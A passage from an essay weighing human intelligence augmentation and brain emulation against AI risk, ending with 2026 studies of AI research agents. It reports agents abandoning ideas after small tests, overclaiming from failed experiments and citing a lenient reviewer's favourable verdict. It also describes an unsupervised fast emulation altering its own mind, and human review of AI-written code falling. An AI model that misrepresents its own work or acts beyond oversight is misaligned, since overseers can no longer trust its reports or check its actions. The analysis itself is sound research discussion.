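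Bostrom thought state risk was low at the time, and that a catastrophe ending humanity's future was very unlikely within a decade if technology stayed as it was. He therefore thought ten more years of preparation were well worth having. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on his book, reports Kenzi Amodei's counterargument from the Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that might explain why we see no other civilisations in space. If the obstacle usually destroys civilisations at about our stage, state risk could be higher than Bostrom assumed. But the obstacle may equally lie in our past, perhaps because life hardly ever begins, so the argument is weak evidence about the next few decades.

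Bostrom tentatively concludes that augmentation is desirable as far as AI risk is concerned, even if the state risk is low and augmentation would bring AI forward. If people have less time only because they are thinking faster, they can do the same amount of thinking before AI arrives. In the example with a state risk of 0.1 per cent, augmentation might bring the transition forward from year 30 to year 20 but leave the step risk at 15 per cent, so the total risk would fall slightly, from 17.5 to 16.7 per cent. More intelligent people would also be in charge when the transition came.

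Bostrom makes an exception for problems that people solve mainly through experience. His example is a future weapon that would give any later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. People might need generations to learn to avoid war, and if intelligence did little to speed up that learning, augmentation would only make the weapon arrive sooner. Preventing dangerous AI is partly a problem of this kind, because it may require governments to trust each other enough to keep to a treaty. Bostrom's conclusion is therefore more convincing if the solution is technical than if it is political.

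Benson-Tilsen thinks growth would make the world safer. *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that if millions of human geniuses were already curing diseases and inventing new technology, people would have less reason to take risks with AI to get the same benefits. A richer society could also afford to monitor AI research and negotiate treaties. As evidence, the essay cites centuries of better health, longer lives and less war, which industrial wealth may have caused.

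But industrial wealth also paid for nuclear weapons and the computers that made modern AI possible. Abundance would also do little to reduce another motive for building AI, the fear that a rival will build it first. The historical trend shows that growth has been good for people on the whole, but not that it reduces the danger from a technology that could kill everyone.

### The reversal test

Arguments about pace depend on guesses, and people's guesses may be biased towards the world they know. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to detect this bias. Someone who thinks that raising and lowering people's intelligence would both be bad must believe the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse. Most values of most quantities are not local optima, so the person needs a reason to think this one is.

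The test moves the burden of proof, but people can sometimes meet it. Evolution probably gave humans hearts of about the right size, so we would expect a larger or smaller heart to be worse. Bostrom and Ord do not think this applies to intelligence. A larger brain needs more energy, and a baby with a larger head was more dangerous to deliver. These drawbacks matter much less now than when food was scarce and nobody could perform a caesarean section.

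Bostrom and Ord also consider the burden of change. The United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even if metric ones are better, because switching is expensive. They reply that societies would have to adapt to augmentation only once, for example by rewriting school curricula, while the benefits would be permanent. They answer fears about unknown consequences by saying that some of those consequences may be wonderful. A group of early human ancestors deciding whether to become as intelligent as modern people could not have foreseen literature or science.

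Benson-Tilsen used the test to defend augmentation, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he also gives a reply to it. The present level of intelligence may be special because institutions have developed around people who have it. Teachers know roughly how to pass on values to children, and regulators know roughly how to tell when an expert is mistaken or lying. These skills might fail with people far more intelligent than anyone teachers and regulators have dealt with. Countries might also fight over augmentation itself and pay less attention to AI.

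The reply meets the demand for an explanation, but it is mainly an argument against sudden change. If institutions have adapted to an average IQ of 100, they could presumably adapt to 115 given enough time. Bostrom and Ord would call the harm from sudden change a transition cost. Their answer that such costs are temporary fails here, because people cannot recover from an AI that kills everyone during the transition.

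Another assumption behind the reply is that institutions will still suit the world if people's intelligence stays the same. But AI is changing the world anyway, so keeping human intelligence at its present level would not preserve the conditions institutions adapted to. Regulators already struggle to understand what AI companies are doing. Augmented regulators might be better able to keep up, though they would have to oversee augmented developers.

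Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test for objections about transition costs. Imagine that a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, and people take a permanent gene therapy to cancel out the effect. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will gradually become more intelligent. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if the increase is acceptable in this case, it should also be acceptable where there was never any poison.

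The story is less persuasive about AI risk. People might refuse to add poison because poisoning people is wrong, whatever they think about AI. The recovery in the story is also gradual, which gives institutions time to adapt.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Strong augmentation is a very large change, and if Dai's inverted U is right, it could have the opposite effect on AI risk from a small gain. The test gives a reason to distrust the feeling that the present level of intelligence must be safest, but it doesn't show whether a particular kind of augmentation would reduce the risk.

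### Restricting augmentation to safety researchers

One way to avoid adding projects would be to give augmentation only to people who work on AI safety. The original example of five projects shows what this could achieve:

| Who has augmentation | Projects and their risks | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 at 10% | 41% |
| The staff of one project | 1 at 5%, 4 at 10% | 38% |
| Safety researchers, whose methods every project adopts | 5 at 5% | 23% |
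| Everyone | 12 at 5% | 46% |

Augmenting researchers at only one careful project does little to reduce the total risk. Even if that project became perfectly safe, the other four would leave a total risk of 34 per cent. Restricted access works well only if the augmented researchers share what they learn and the other projects use it.

Muehlhauser thought it would be extremely hard to keep augmentation secret. He could imagine one exception, a powerful technique that carried about a 10 per cent chance of cancer. A few people devoted to Friendly AI might accept that risk, while most AI researchers would not. But such a technique might also attract reckless people. Benson-Tilsen suggests that early users of augmentation could be unusually overconfident and unwilling to follow rules, which are bad qualities in someone who has to decide whether an AI is safe.

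Benson-Tilsen expects the most feasible route to strong augmentation to be reproductive technology that lets parents choose among genetic possibilities for their future children. Nobody can restrict such a technology to safety researchers, because the people it augments have not yet chosen a profession. A project could offer it to parents who care about AI safety, but their children might grow up to disagree with them or to take a higher-paying job at an AI company.

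He also has ethical objections. Companies already screen embryos so that parents can reduce their children's risk of disease, and he thinks society has a strong interest in equal access to such technology once the expensive early stages are over. Withholding it from most people could cause serious and justified conflict. Whoever controlled access would also have to decide who counted as a safety researcher, which would give a small group great power.

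Benson-Tilsen argues that wide access to augmentation could improve safety. Societies usually rely on a majority to restrain a minority that behaves dangerously. If only a few people had augmentation, they might use it to escape regulation, or begin to behave dangerously because nobody could stop them. If everyone had it, the majority would also become better at enforcing rules. This is in tension with the arguments in his second essay that intelligence helps research more than it helps regulation, although the majority might still be better off than if only the minority were augmented.

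Benson-Tilsen repeated his support for wide access in *New cause area*, a March 2026 post in which he asked effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, to fund human intelligence amplification. One critic replied that the inventors of a technology do not control how societies use it, and that people who see another group as genetically inferior have repeatedly committed atrocities. The critic added that if one country adopted augmentation and its neighbour banned it, the first might despise the second. Benson-Tilsen answered that augmented children would vary too much to form a distinct class, but he agreed that the worry was a reason to make the technology cheap, safe and legal for everyone. He also wanted a diverse liberal democracy to introduce it first.

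Another commenter proposed a compromise in which a charity would offer free augmentation to people who also accepted some form of moral enhancement, such as greater empathy. This would keep access open while trying to influence how people used their new abilities. But nobody has a reliable method of moral enhancement, and the charity would have to decide what counts as a moral improvement. People who could afford augmentation could also buy it without accepting the condition.

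Governments could instead leave augmentation open and limit the number of advanced AI projects, for example by licensing large data centres. If five projects could use augmented staff and nobody else could build advanced AI, the total risk in the example would be 23 per cent, the same as in the best case of restricted access. Nobody would have to decide who should be allowed augmentation. The limit would work only while advanced AI needed large data centres, and augmented people doing speculative research could remove that need.

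## Genetic enhancement, brain implants and brain emulation: how much and how soon

Intelligence augmentation can prevent AI accidents only if it raises intelligence by a useful amount and the people who benefit are working on AI before anyone builds the dangerous systems. The only genetic method on sale produces small gains. Methods that might add 30 to 50 IQ points are still in development, and the most promising would work only for people who have not yet been born.

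### Choosing among embryos

A couple who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or intelligence. The couple then try to have a child from the embryo with the highest score. The laboratory doesn't alter the embryo's DNA, so the couple could have had the same child by chance.

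Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much IQ this could add. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their work, reports that they simulated 10 million couples, and that the best of ten embryos averaged 11.5 points more than a random one. A simple formula gives the same result:

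average gain = 15 × i × r/√2

Here i is how many standard deviations the best embryo's score is above the average, which is 1.54 for ten embryos, and r is how many standard deviations intelligence rises between siblings when the score rises by one standard deviation. The formula divides by √2 because siblings' scores vary less than strangers' do. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points corresponds to an r of about 0.71. A score would reach this r if genes accounted for half of the variation in IQ and the score captured their whole effect.

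Real scores have been much weaker. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the top-scoring embryo would be only about 2.5 IQ points above the average. The study also looked at height in 28 families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

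The scores have improved since then. Live Science (2026) names four companies that offer this kind of selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. A score can look better than it is by picking up genes that are merely common in well-off families. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* says companies therefore need to test their scores on siblings, who share a family background. The developers of one commercial score did this with 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large medical database. They found a correlation of 0.36 between the score and results on a 13-question reasoning test. After correcting for the short test's unreliability, they estimated a correlation of 0.46 with intelligence itself.

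The table applies the formula to both values of r.

| Embryos to choose from | Average gain on Shulman and Bostrom's assumption (r = 0.71) | Average gain with the commercial score (r = 0.46) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 7.4 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 12.1 points |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 15.7 points |

Even a thousand embryos would not produce strong augmentation, and couples rarely have more than about ten. Some embryos fail to develop after transfer, so couples sometimes have to use the next best. If each of ten embryos had a 50 per cent chance of becoming a child, the average gain would fall from 7.4 points to about 5.4.

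Other researchers cannot fully check the commercial score, because its developers kept the method secret. One of their paper's three reviewers recommended rejecting it unless they disclosed the method. The score was also weaker for people without European ancestry, and about a third weaker among African Americans. A sceptical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, nevertheless reaches a similar figure, a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. It adds that one person's results on two tests taken a month apart typically differ by 8 points.

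An average gain is also a poor guide to how intelligent a particular child will be. Given ordinary differences between siblings, a child selected from ten embryos using the commercial score would have about a 70 per cent chance of being more intelligent than an unselected sibling. A laboratory that hoped to recruit such children once they grew up would still have to look for the most able adults, as it does now.

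If gains this small are worth having, there are cheaper ways to get them. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post *New cause area* pointed out that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity, may be able to raise IQ for less than a dollar a point by protecting children from lead. Benson-Tilsen welcomed this but replied that humanity particularly needs more exceptionally intelligent people, and that the gain from removing lead can't be repeated.

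### Repeating the selection

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They saw much more potential in combining it with sperm and eggs made from stem cells. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into sperm and eggs, use these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom thought the sperm and eggs might mature within six months, so five rounds could take two and a half years, whereas five human generations take more than a century.

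Choosing the best of ten embryos five times would add 57 points if every round worked as well as the first and the score was as good as Shulman and Bostrom assumed. With the commercial score, the total would be about 37 points, which is still strong augmentation. The real gain would probably be smaller, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs. The score also takes its weights from data on ordinary people, and nobody could check whether it still predicted intelligence in genomes unlike any that had existed before.

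Repeated selection also risks inbreeding. To avoid it, a laboratory would need to start with many donors or devote some of the selection to removing harmful genes. The children would be less closely related to the people raising them than children usually are, a drawback that parents would notice.

The main technical obstacle is making the sperm and eggs. Biologists have bred mice this way but not people. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first human birth from such cells by 2033. The same article cites surveys in which 13 to 28 per cent of the public approved of selecting embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compared this to attitudes towards IVF, which became much more favourable after the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

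### Editing embryos and adult brains

Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly rather than relying on a good combination to appear. *Embryo Editing* describes two advantages. Parents wouldn't need a large number of embryos, because a laboratory could edit just the one it plans to use. If that embryo failed, the laboratory could make the same changes to another, whereas selection would leave the parents with a lower-scoring embryo.

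Editing embryos requires better genetic knowledge than selecting them. A variant can predict intelligence only because people usually inherit it together with another variant that actually affects intelligence. This makes no difference to selection, but editing the wrong variant would achieve nothing. Supporters hope that larger genetic databases will solve this problem. *How to Make Superbabies*, a post in favour of embryo editing, claims that 300 edits, based on a million genomes paired with IQ scores, could give someone a greater predisposition to genius than anyone who has ever lived. This is an untested projection from genetic statistics.

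Making hundreds of edits safely is much harder than making one. If each edit had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious unintended change, an embryo with 300 edits would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one (one minus 0.999 to the power of 300). The only children known to have been born from edited embryos came from He Jiankui's experiments in China in 2018, in which he tried to change a single gene to protect them from HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away".

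Editing adults' genes would be far more useful against AI risk, because the people treated could already be AI researchers. A virus or a tiny fat particle would carry the editing machinery into brain cells. Doctors have begun to edit cells inside patients' bodies. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, by correcting a single mutation in his liver cells. But the liver readily takes up particles from the blood, while the blood-brain barrier keeps most of them out of the brain. Raising intelligence would also require many edits in each of billions of neurons. Some of those edits would come too late, since many genes that influence intelligence do so while the brain is growing.

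Benson-Tilsen also points out that millions of people provide natural experiments in the effects of inherited genes, but nobody has comparable data on what happens when those genes change in an adult. Animal tests can show whether a treatment is safe but not how much it would raise human intelligence. Each human trial might take a year or more, and volunteers who took IQ tests repeatedly would improve through practice. He therefore expects adult methods to take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and says he would probably join such an effort if one existed.

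### Brain implants

Successful brain implants have so far mostly restored lost abilities. In 2024 Neuralink put a device with 1,024 electrodes into the brain of Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, and he learned to move a computer cursor by thinking about it. That year, Card and colleagues described a man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of motor neurone disease. Their implant, with 256 electrodes, turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97 per cent of the words correct.

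These devices help because they bridge a break between the brain and the muscles, and a healthy person has no such break. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, so people rarely fail to solve a problem because information reaches them too slowly. Making sense of the information is much harder, and a faster connection wouldn't make it easier.

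Research on memory comes closer to raising ability. In 2018 Hampson and colleagues recorded brain activity in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, which helps form memories. They then stimulated the hippocampus with patterns based on each patient's own successful memories, and performance on memory tests improved by about 35 per cent. But epilepsy often damages memory, so this too may have restored lost ability. Remembering more pictures in a test is also very different from finding flaws in a safety argument.

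Strong augmentation might need an implant that exchanges signals with a large part of the cortex. Today's devices have about 1,000 electrodes, or one for every 80 million neurons in the brain. If that number grew tenfold every four years, devices would have a million electrodes in about 12 years, but engineers would still have to discover what signals to send. An implant that connected a researcher to an AI could be useful sooner, but it would carry the same risks as any other AI assistant.

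### When augmented researchers would start work

A commenter on *New cause area* called time the biggest obstacle, because an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. The table adds this delay to rough dates. The date for repeated selection is five years after the Metaculus forecast, and the dates for embryo editing and adult methods are assumptions.

| Method | First births or treatments | Researchers at work | Possible gain |
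|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among ten embryos | 2027 | 2047 to 2052 | 5 to 7 points |
| Repeated selection | 2038 | 2058 to 2063 | 30 points or more |
| Editing embryos | 2040 | 2060 to 2065 | 30 points or more |
| Adult editing or implants | 2046 | 2048 to 2051 | Unknown |

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. One of the faster ones came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in May 2026. He saw a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. The children in the table will all still be too young to read at the end of 2028.

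The Forecasting Research Institute published a much slower forecast in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform a very good professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Together, these answers suggest about a 60 per cent chance that it will not have happened by 2050. Even so, researchers born through repeated selection would not start work before 2058. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is underestimating progress.

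Benson-Tilsen first replies that nobody should be very confident in the fast forecasts. He thinks it is unreasonable to give more than about an 80 per cent chance that AI will be more generally intelligent than people within 15 years. In his view, today's AI systems get most of their abilities from the enormous amount of human work they have learned from, and are still much worse than people at forming new concepts and learning from a few examples. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 make this view harder to defend, because they include many proofs that no human had written. But they do not settle the matter, because a system could prove new theorems by combining known methods.

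His second reply is that augmentation is worth speeding up even if it will probably come too late. Suppose it would make the world safe from AI in 50 years, and extra funding could bring that forward to 40. The funding makes a difference if dangerous AI would otherwise arrive between those two dates. The chance of this depends on how likely dangerous AI is to arrive in any given year:

| Chance of dangerous AI each year | No such AI after 40 years | No such AI after 50 years | Benefit of acting ten years sooner |
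|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 percentage point |
| 30% | under 1 in a million | under 1 in a million | almost none |

A one-point reduction in the risk of extinction would be extremely valuable, and few people work on augmentation, so one more person might make an unusually large difference. But the calculation assumes that dangerous AI always causes a catastrophe if it arrives first, and that augmentation always prevents one if it comes in time. If each assumption held half the time, the benefit in the first row would fall to about 1.3 percentage points. Clark's forecast is close to the last row, where speeding up augmentation achieves almost nothing unless somebody also delays AI.

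### Why augmentation would need a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this conclusion. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they write that augmentation is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They think that even if AI-assisted medicine quickly produced people more intelligent than Einstein, those people could not design a safe superintelligence under the time pressure of a race. They want AI companies shut down first. They argue that people who dislike human enhancement could support a shutdown too, and leave the disagreement about augmentation until the immediate danger has passed.

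The halt would have to last much longer than most slowdowns proposed in 2026. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. The AI Futures Project's proposal would delay superintelligence until 2040, when a child born in 2027 would be 13. If researchers produced by repeated selection started work around 2060 and needed ten years, the halt would have to last until about 2070.

An agreement might not survive that long. If a halt had a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 45 per cent chance of lasting 40 years and a 55 per cent chance of lasting 30. With a 5 per cent chance each year, the figures would be 13 and 21 per cent. Bringing augmentation forward by ten years would therefore also make the halt more likely to last long enough. Benson-Tilsen values getting a long-term solution one year sooner as much as making a pause last one year longer. He also thinks a pause would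 be wasted if nobody used it to prepare for what came afterwards.

Ordinary researchers would also be working during the halt, and Muehlhauser guessed that they would need 50 to 150 years. If they need about 50, a halt long enough to raise and train augmented researchers would give ordinary ones most of the time they needed, and augmentation would matter mainly as insurance. It would matter much more if ordinary researchers would never reach the answer, or if they needed 150 years, because few people would expect a halt to last that long.

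Yudkowsky and Soares are not certain that augmentation would succeed either. Of many options, they currently find it the most promising, and they recommend exploring others that don't depend on AI. They think biotechnology researchers have promising ideas, and that narrow AI designed for biology might help. A halt on general AI could allow such narrow tools, but only if regulators could tell them apart from research that made AI more generally capable.

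### Brain emulation as an alternative

Brain emulation would avoid the long wait for children to grow up, because the emulated person would begin as a copy of an adult. It means running a detailed model of a particular brain so that it thinks as that brain did. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary, for example, might imitate the writer well but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions. An emulation would either remember the event or say that it did not.

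The distinction matters for safety research because a simulation of a careful scientist might write convincing reviews of AI designs without doing any of the reasoning that made the scientist careful. An emulation would form its opinions in the same way as the scientist, so it should find the same flaws.

To emulate a brain, researchers first record how neurons behave in a living animal, since a map of connections does not reveal how strongly or how quickly each neuron responds. They then preserve a brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices and use software to trace every neuron and its connections. Finally, they build a computer model from both kinds of data and compare its activity and behaviour with the animal's to find out what they still need to measure.

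| Work | Best results by 2025 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Activity in nearly all of a young zebrafish's brain, and in about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex | Every electrical pulse from every neuron, which nobody has recorded in any animal |
| Mapping | Several complete maps of an adult fruit fly's brain | A complete map of any mammal's brain, and most information about the molecules at each connection |
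| Running | Worm models that reproduce particular behaviours, and simplified models approaching the scale of a human brain | Enough data to make the models accurate |

In 2025 a group of laboratories called MICrONS also published a map of about one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with recordings from roughly 75,000 of its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues say that such matched data from one individual are exceptionally rare. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times that volume, and a human brain more than a million times.

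The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Reducing the total to $1 billion would require the cost per neuron to fall another 8,600-fold, which would take about 70 years at the average rate since 1986. AI tools for tracing neurons could speed this up, although mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated than a fish's, and people still have to correct the software's mistakes.

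Computing power may be less of an obstacle. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing one four-byte number for each would take 400 terabytes, which would fit on about 2,000 AI chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each. Large data centres already have far more chips. However, nobody knows how much detail is necessary, and an accurate model may need many numbers for each connection. The chips would also have to exchange data very quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so the field could speed up considerably if it attracted more money and staff.

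### Why emulated researchers might be safer

An emulation of a kind, careful person should start with that person's motives, so some supporters of emulation hope it would be easier to align than other AI. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about biological augmentation, describing humans as "pre-aligned" because even the most intelligent people share the basic social motives of everyone else. But they apply this to modest changes, and expect the remaining problems to be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic to begin with, become more intelligent slowly and work in a well-designed institution.

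Emulations could also work very fast. A hundred copies of a researcher, each running at ten times normal speed, would do a thousand years of thinking in a year. The researcher would be no more intelligent, so a thousand years of ordinary effort might still not solve a problem that needs someone more intelligent than Einstein. But if the project used the extra time for safety, there would be less pressure to approve a design before anyone had finished checking it.

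A project could also test an emulation in ways impossible with a living person. It could show the same unsafe design to a thousand identical copies, presenting it differently to each, and count how many approved it. If 20 did, the project would know that this researcher accepted that flaw about 2 per cent of the time. It could then restart from the original copy, which would have no memory of the test. Running and deleting copies of someone who may be conscious raises serious ethical problems.

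Copies of one emulated person would be poor at checking one another's work because they would share the same blind spots. Emulating several people who think differently would be safer.

### The accidents that emulation could add

An emulation might have a small flaw that nobody noticed. Current models mostly leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that influence mood, attention and motivation across large parts of the brain. An emulation that didn't model them accurately might do well on a reasoning test but be less cautious than the original person, or stop caring about other people after months of isolation. Its makers would then have wrongly accepted a powerful system because it talked like someone they trusted.

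Speed would also make mistakes harder to catch. If an emulation ran at 100 times normal speed, 12 hours without supervision would give it 50 days to act. It could use that time to experiment with changes to its own mind, and each change might weaken the human motives that had made it seem safe. Its copies could also end up with a company that wanted them to make AI more capable.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that emulation would probably be followed by a second dangerous transition, when somebody built a more capable AI that was not an emulation. Emulation therefore reduces the total risk only if it makes the second transition safer by enough to offset the risk of the first. To use invented figures, suppose building advanced AI directly carries a 20 per cent risk. If emulation carries a 5 per cent risk but cuts the later risk to 12 per cent, the total falls to 16.4 per cent.

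Bostrom's main worry is that an attempt to build emulations would first produce neuromorphic AI, which copies some of the brain's methods without copying a person. Engineers might learn how the cortex stores concepts or learns from a few examples, and use this to improve an AI long before they could reproduce anyone's motives. Bostrom thinks neuromorphic AI could be more dangerous than either a complete emulation or an AI designed without copying the brain. If neuromorphic AI carries a 40 per cent risk in the example, promoting emulation would increase the total risk whenever it had more than about a 15 per cent chance of producing neuromorphic AI first.

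Partial knowledge of the brain has helped AI before. Kunihiko Fukushima based his neocognitron, a pattern-recognition program from around 1980, on discoveries about the visual cortex of cats, and it became a forerunner of the networks that later transformed image recognition. But developers have built today's most capable systems with little further help from neuroscience. Another idea from the brain might therefore add less now than it would have when Bostrom was writing in 2014, unless it addressed something AI still does badly, such as learning from little data.

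The order of discoveries would affect this danger. If scanning became cheap before anyone understood much about the brain, people could copy a whole brain without first learning which of its methods to borrow. Zanichelli and colleagues instead recommend studying worms, fish and flies in great detail to find out which biological features an emulation needs, partly because successful emulations of small animals would justify the cost of larger projects. This would reduce the risk of an inaccurate emulation, but it might also show AI developers which features are worth copying. Research on a fly may reveal little about human reasoning, so the danger would probably grow as the work moved on to mammals.

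Benson-Tilsen prefers genetic methods because he expects emulation to take longer and considers it very dangerous. A halt on AI development would also affect emulation more directly than it would affect genetic selection. Emulation researchers depend on AI to trace neurons through millions of images, and they need large computers to run the resulting emulation. An agreement strict enough to prevent a secret superintelligence project might therefore stop them from using either, while one that made exceptions for emulation would leave open a route to neuromorphic AI.

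## AI research assistants in place of smarter people

AI systems already write code for researchers, run experiments and review papers, so researchers can get help without waiting for augmented colleagues. An AI assistant lets a team do more work and may improve the team's judgement of that work, but it makes the team depend on a system whose safety is uncertain.

Extra output from AI research assistants does little for safety by itself. A team that examines ten times as many designs with the same error rates will approve ten times as many unsafe ones, and each approved design will be no more likely to be safe. Safety improves only if AI helps the team propose better designs or catch more bad ones, and if people know how far to trust the results.

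### Research with a score to aim at

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train other models to behave better. They chose ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, spend about half an hour training a small model with it, and send the model to a separate program for scoring.

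The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 40 to 70 per cent would therefore have closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five tests. Closing 64 per cent of the gap on one test and 16 per cent on another gives a mean of 32 per cent, while closing 80 per cent on one and nothing on the other gives zero. This scoring stopped agents from fixing a fault in one setting and ignoring it elsewhere. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

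For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. But when the agents worked towards only one test, their methods did not generalise. The choice of tests, which people had made, therefore mattered a great deal.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

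The agents' best result was the highest of about 150 scores, so it exaggerates how well the method worked. If every method were equally good and the scores had random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 would score about 8 points above its true value. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas for each fault, would score only about 3 points above.

The human results may be more relevant to augmentation. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both reduced the fault and left the model's general abilities intact. Experienced researchers often could not identify a good fix without trying it. The agents succeeded by making many attempts, which would not be possible with a superintelligence if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that we would get only one. Chen and colleagues did not ask the agents to predict which methods would work, so we don't know whether the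 agents can judge an untested method any better than people can.

### Research without a score

Many questions in AI research have no agreed way to score the answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables has been given an unfamiliar kind of data. For each question, an agent based on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

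They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but gave up on promising ideas after small tests. In the project on tables, the agent abandoned six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no method of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

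The agent drew too broad a conclusion from a few failed experiments. A safety team could make the opposite mistake by testing a model for six kinds of deception, finding none and declaring the model honest.

The agents were better at criticising their work than at improving it. Each could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer. In about 15 rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the experts later made. But it was too generous, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers the experts thought much worse. The agents responded to its reviews mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents also cited a favourable verdict that the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools had given an early draft.

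Kirgis and colleagues point out that the AI reviewer was tested only on bad papers, so the results don't show whether it would accept a good one. Its false acceptance rate looked low, but a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have a low rate, and it would be no help in finding a safe design.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. Several of the project's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes. They plan to test stronger models, which could do better.

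The two studies suggest that Opus 4.8 was a useful researcher when somebody else had decided how to measure success. In Chen's experiment, the agents learned from a program whether each method had worked. In Kirgis's experiment, the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as good evidence, and they did it badly. Judging whether a new AI design is safe requires the ability to decide what counts as good evidence.

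### More output and less review

As AI assistants produce more work, people have to review it faster or review less of it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for approval. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, the researchers estimated that AI had increased each developer's output about 1.5 times. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

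The company's total output rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The table applies these percentages to 100 pull requests at the start and 310 at the end.

| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
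| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

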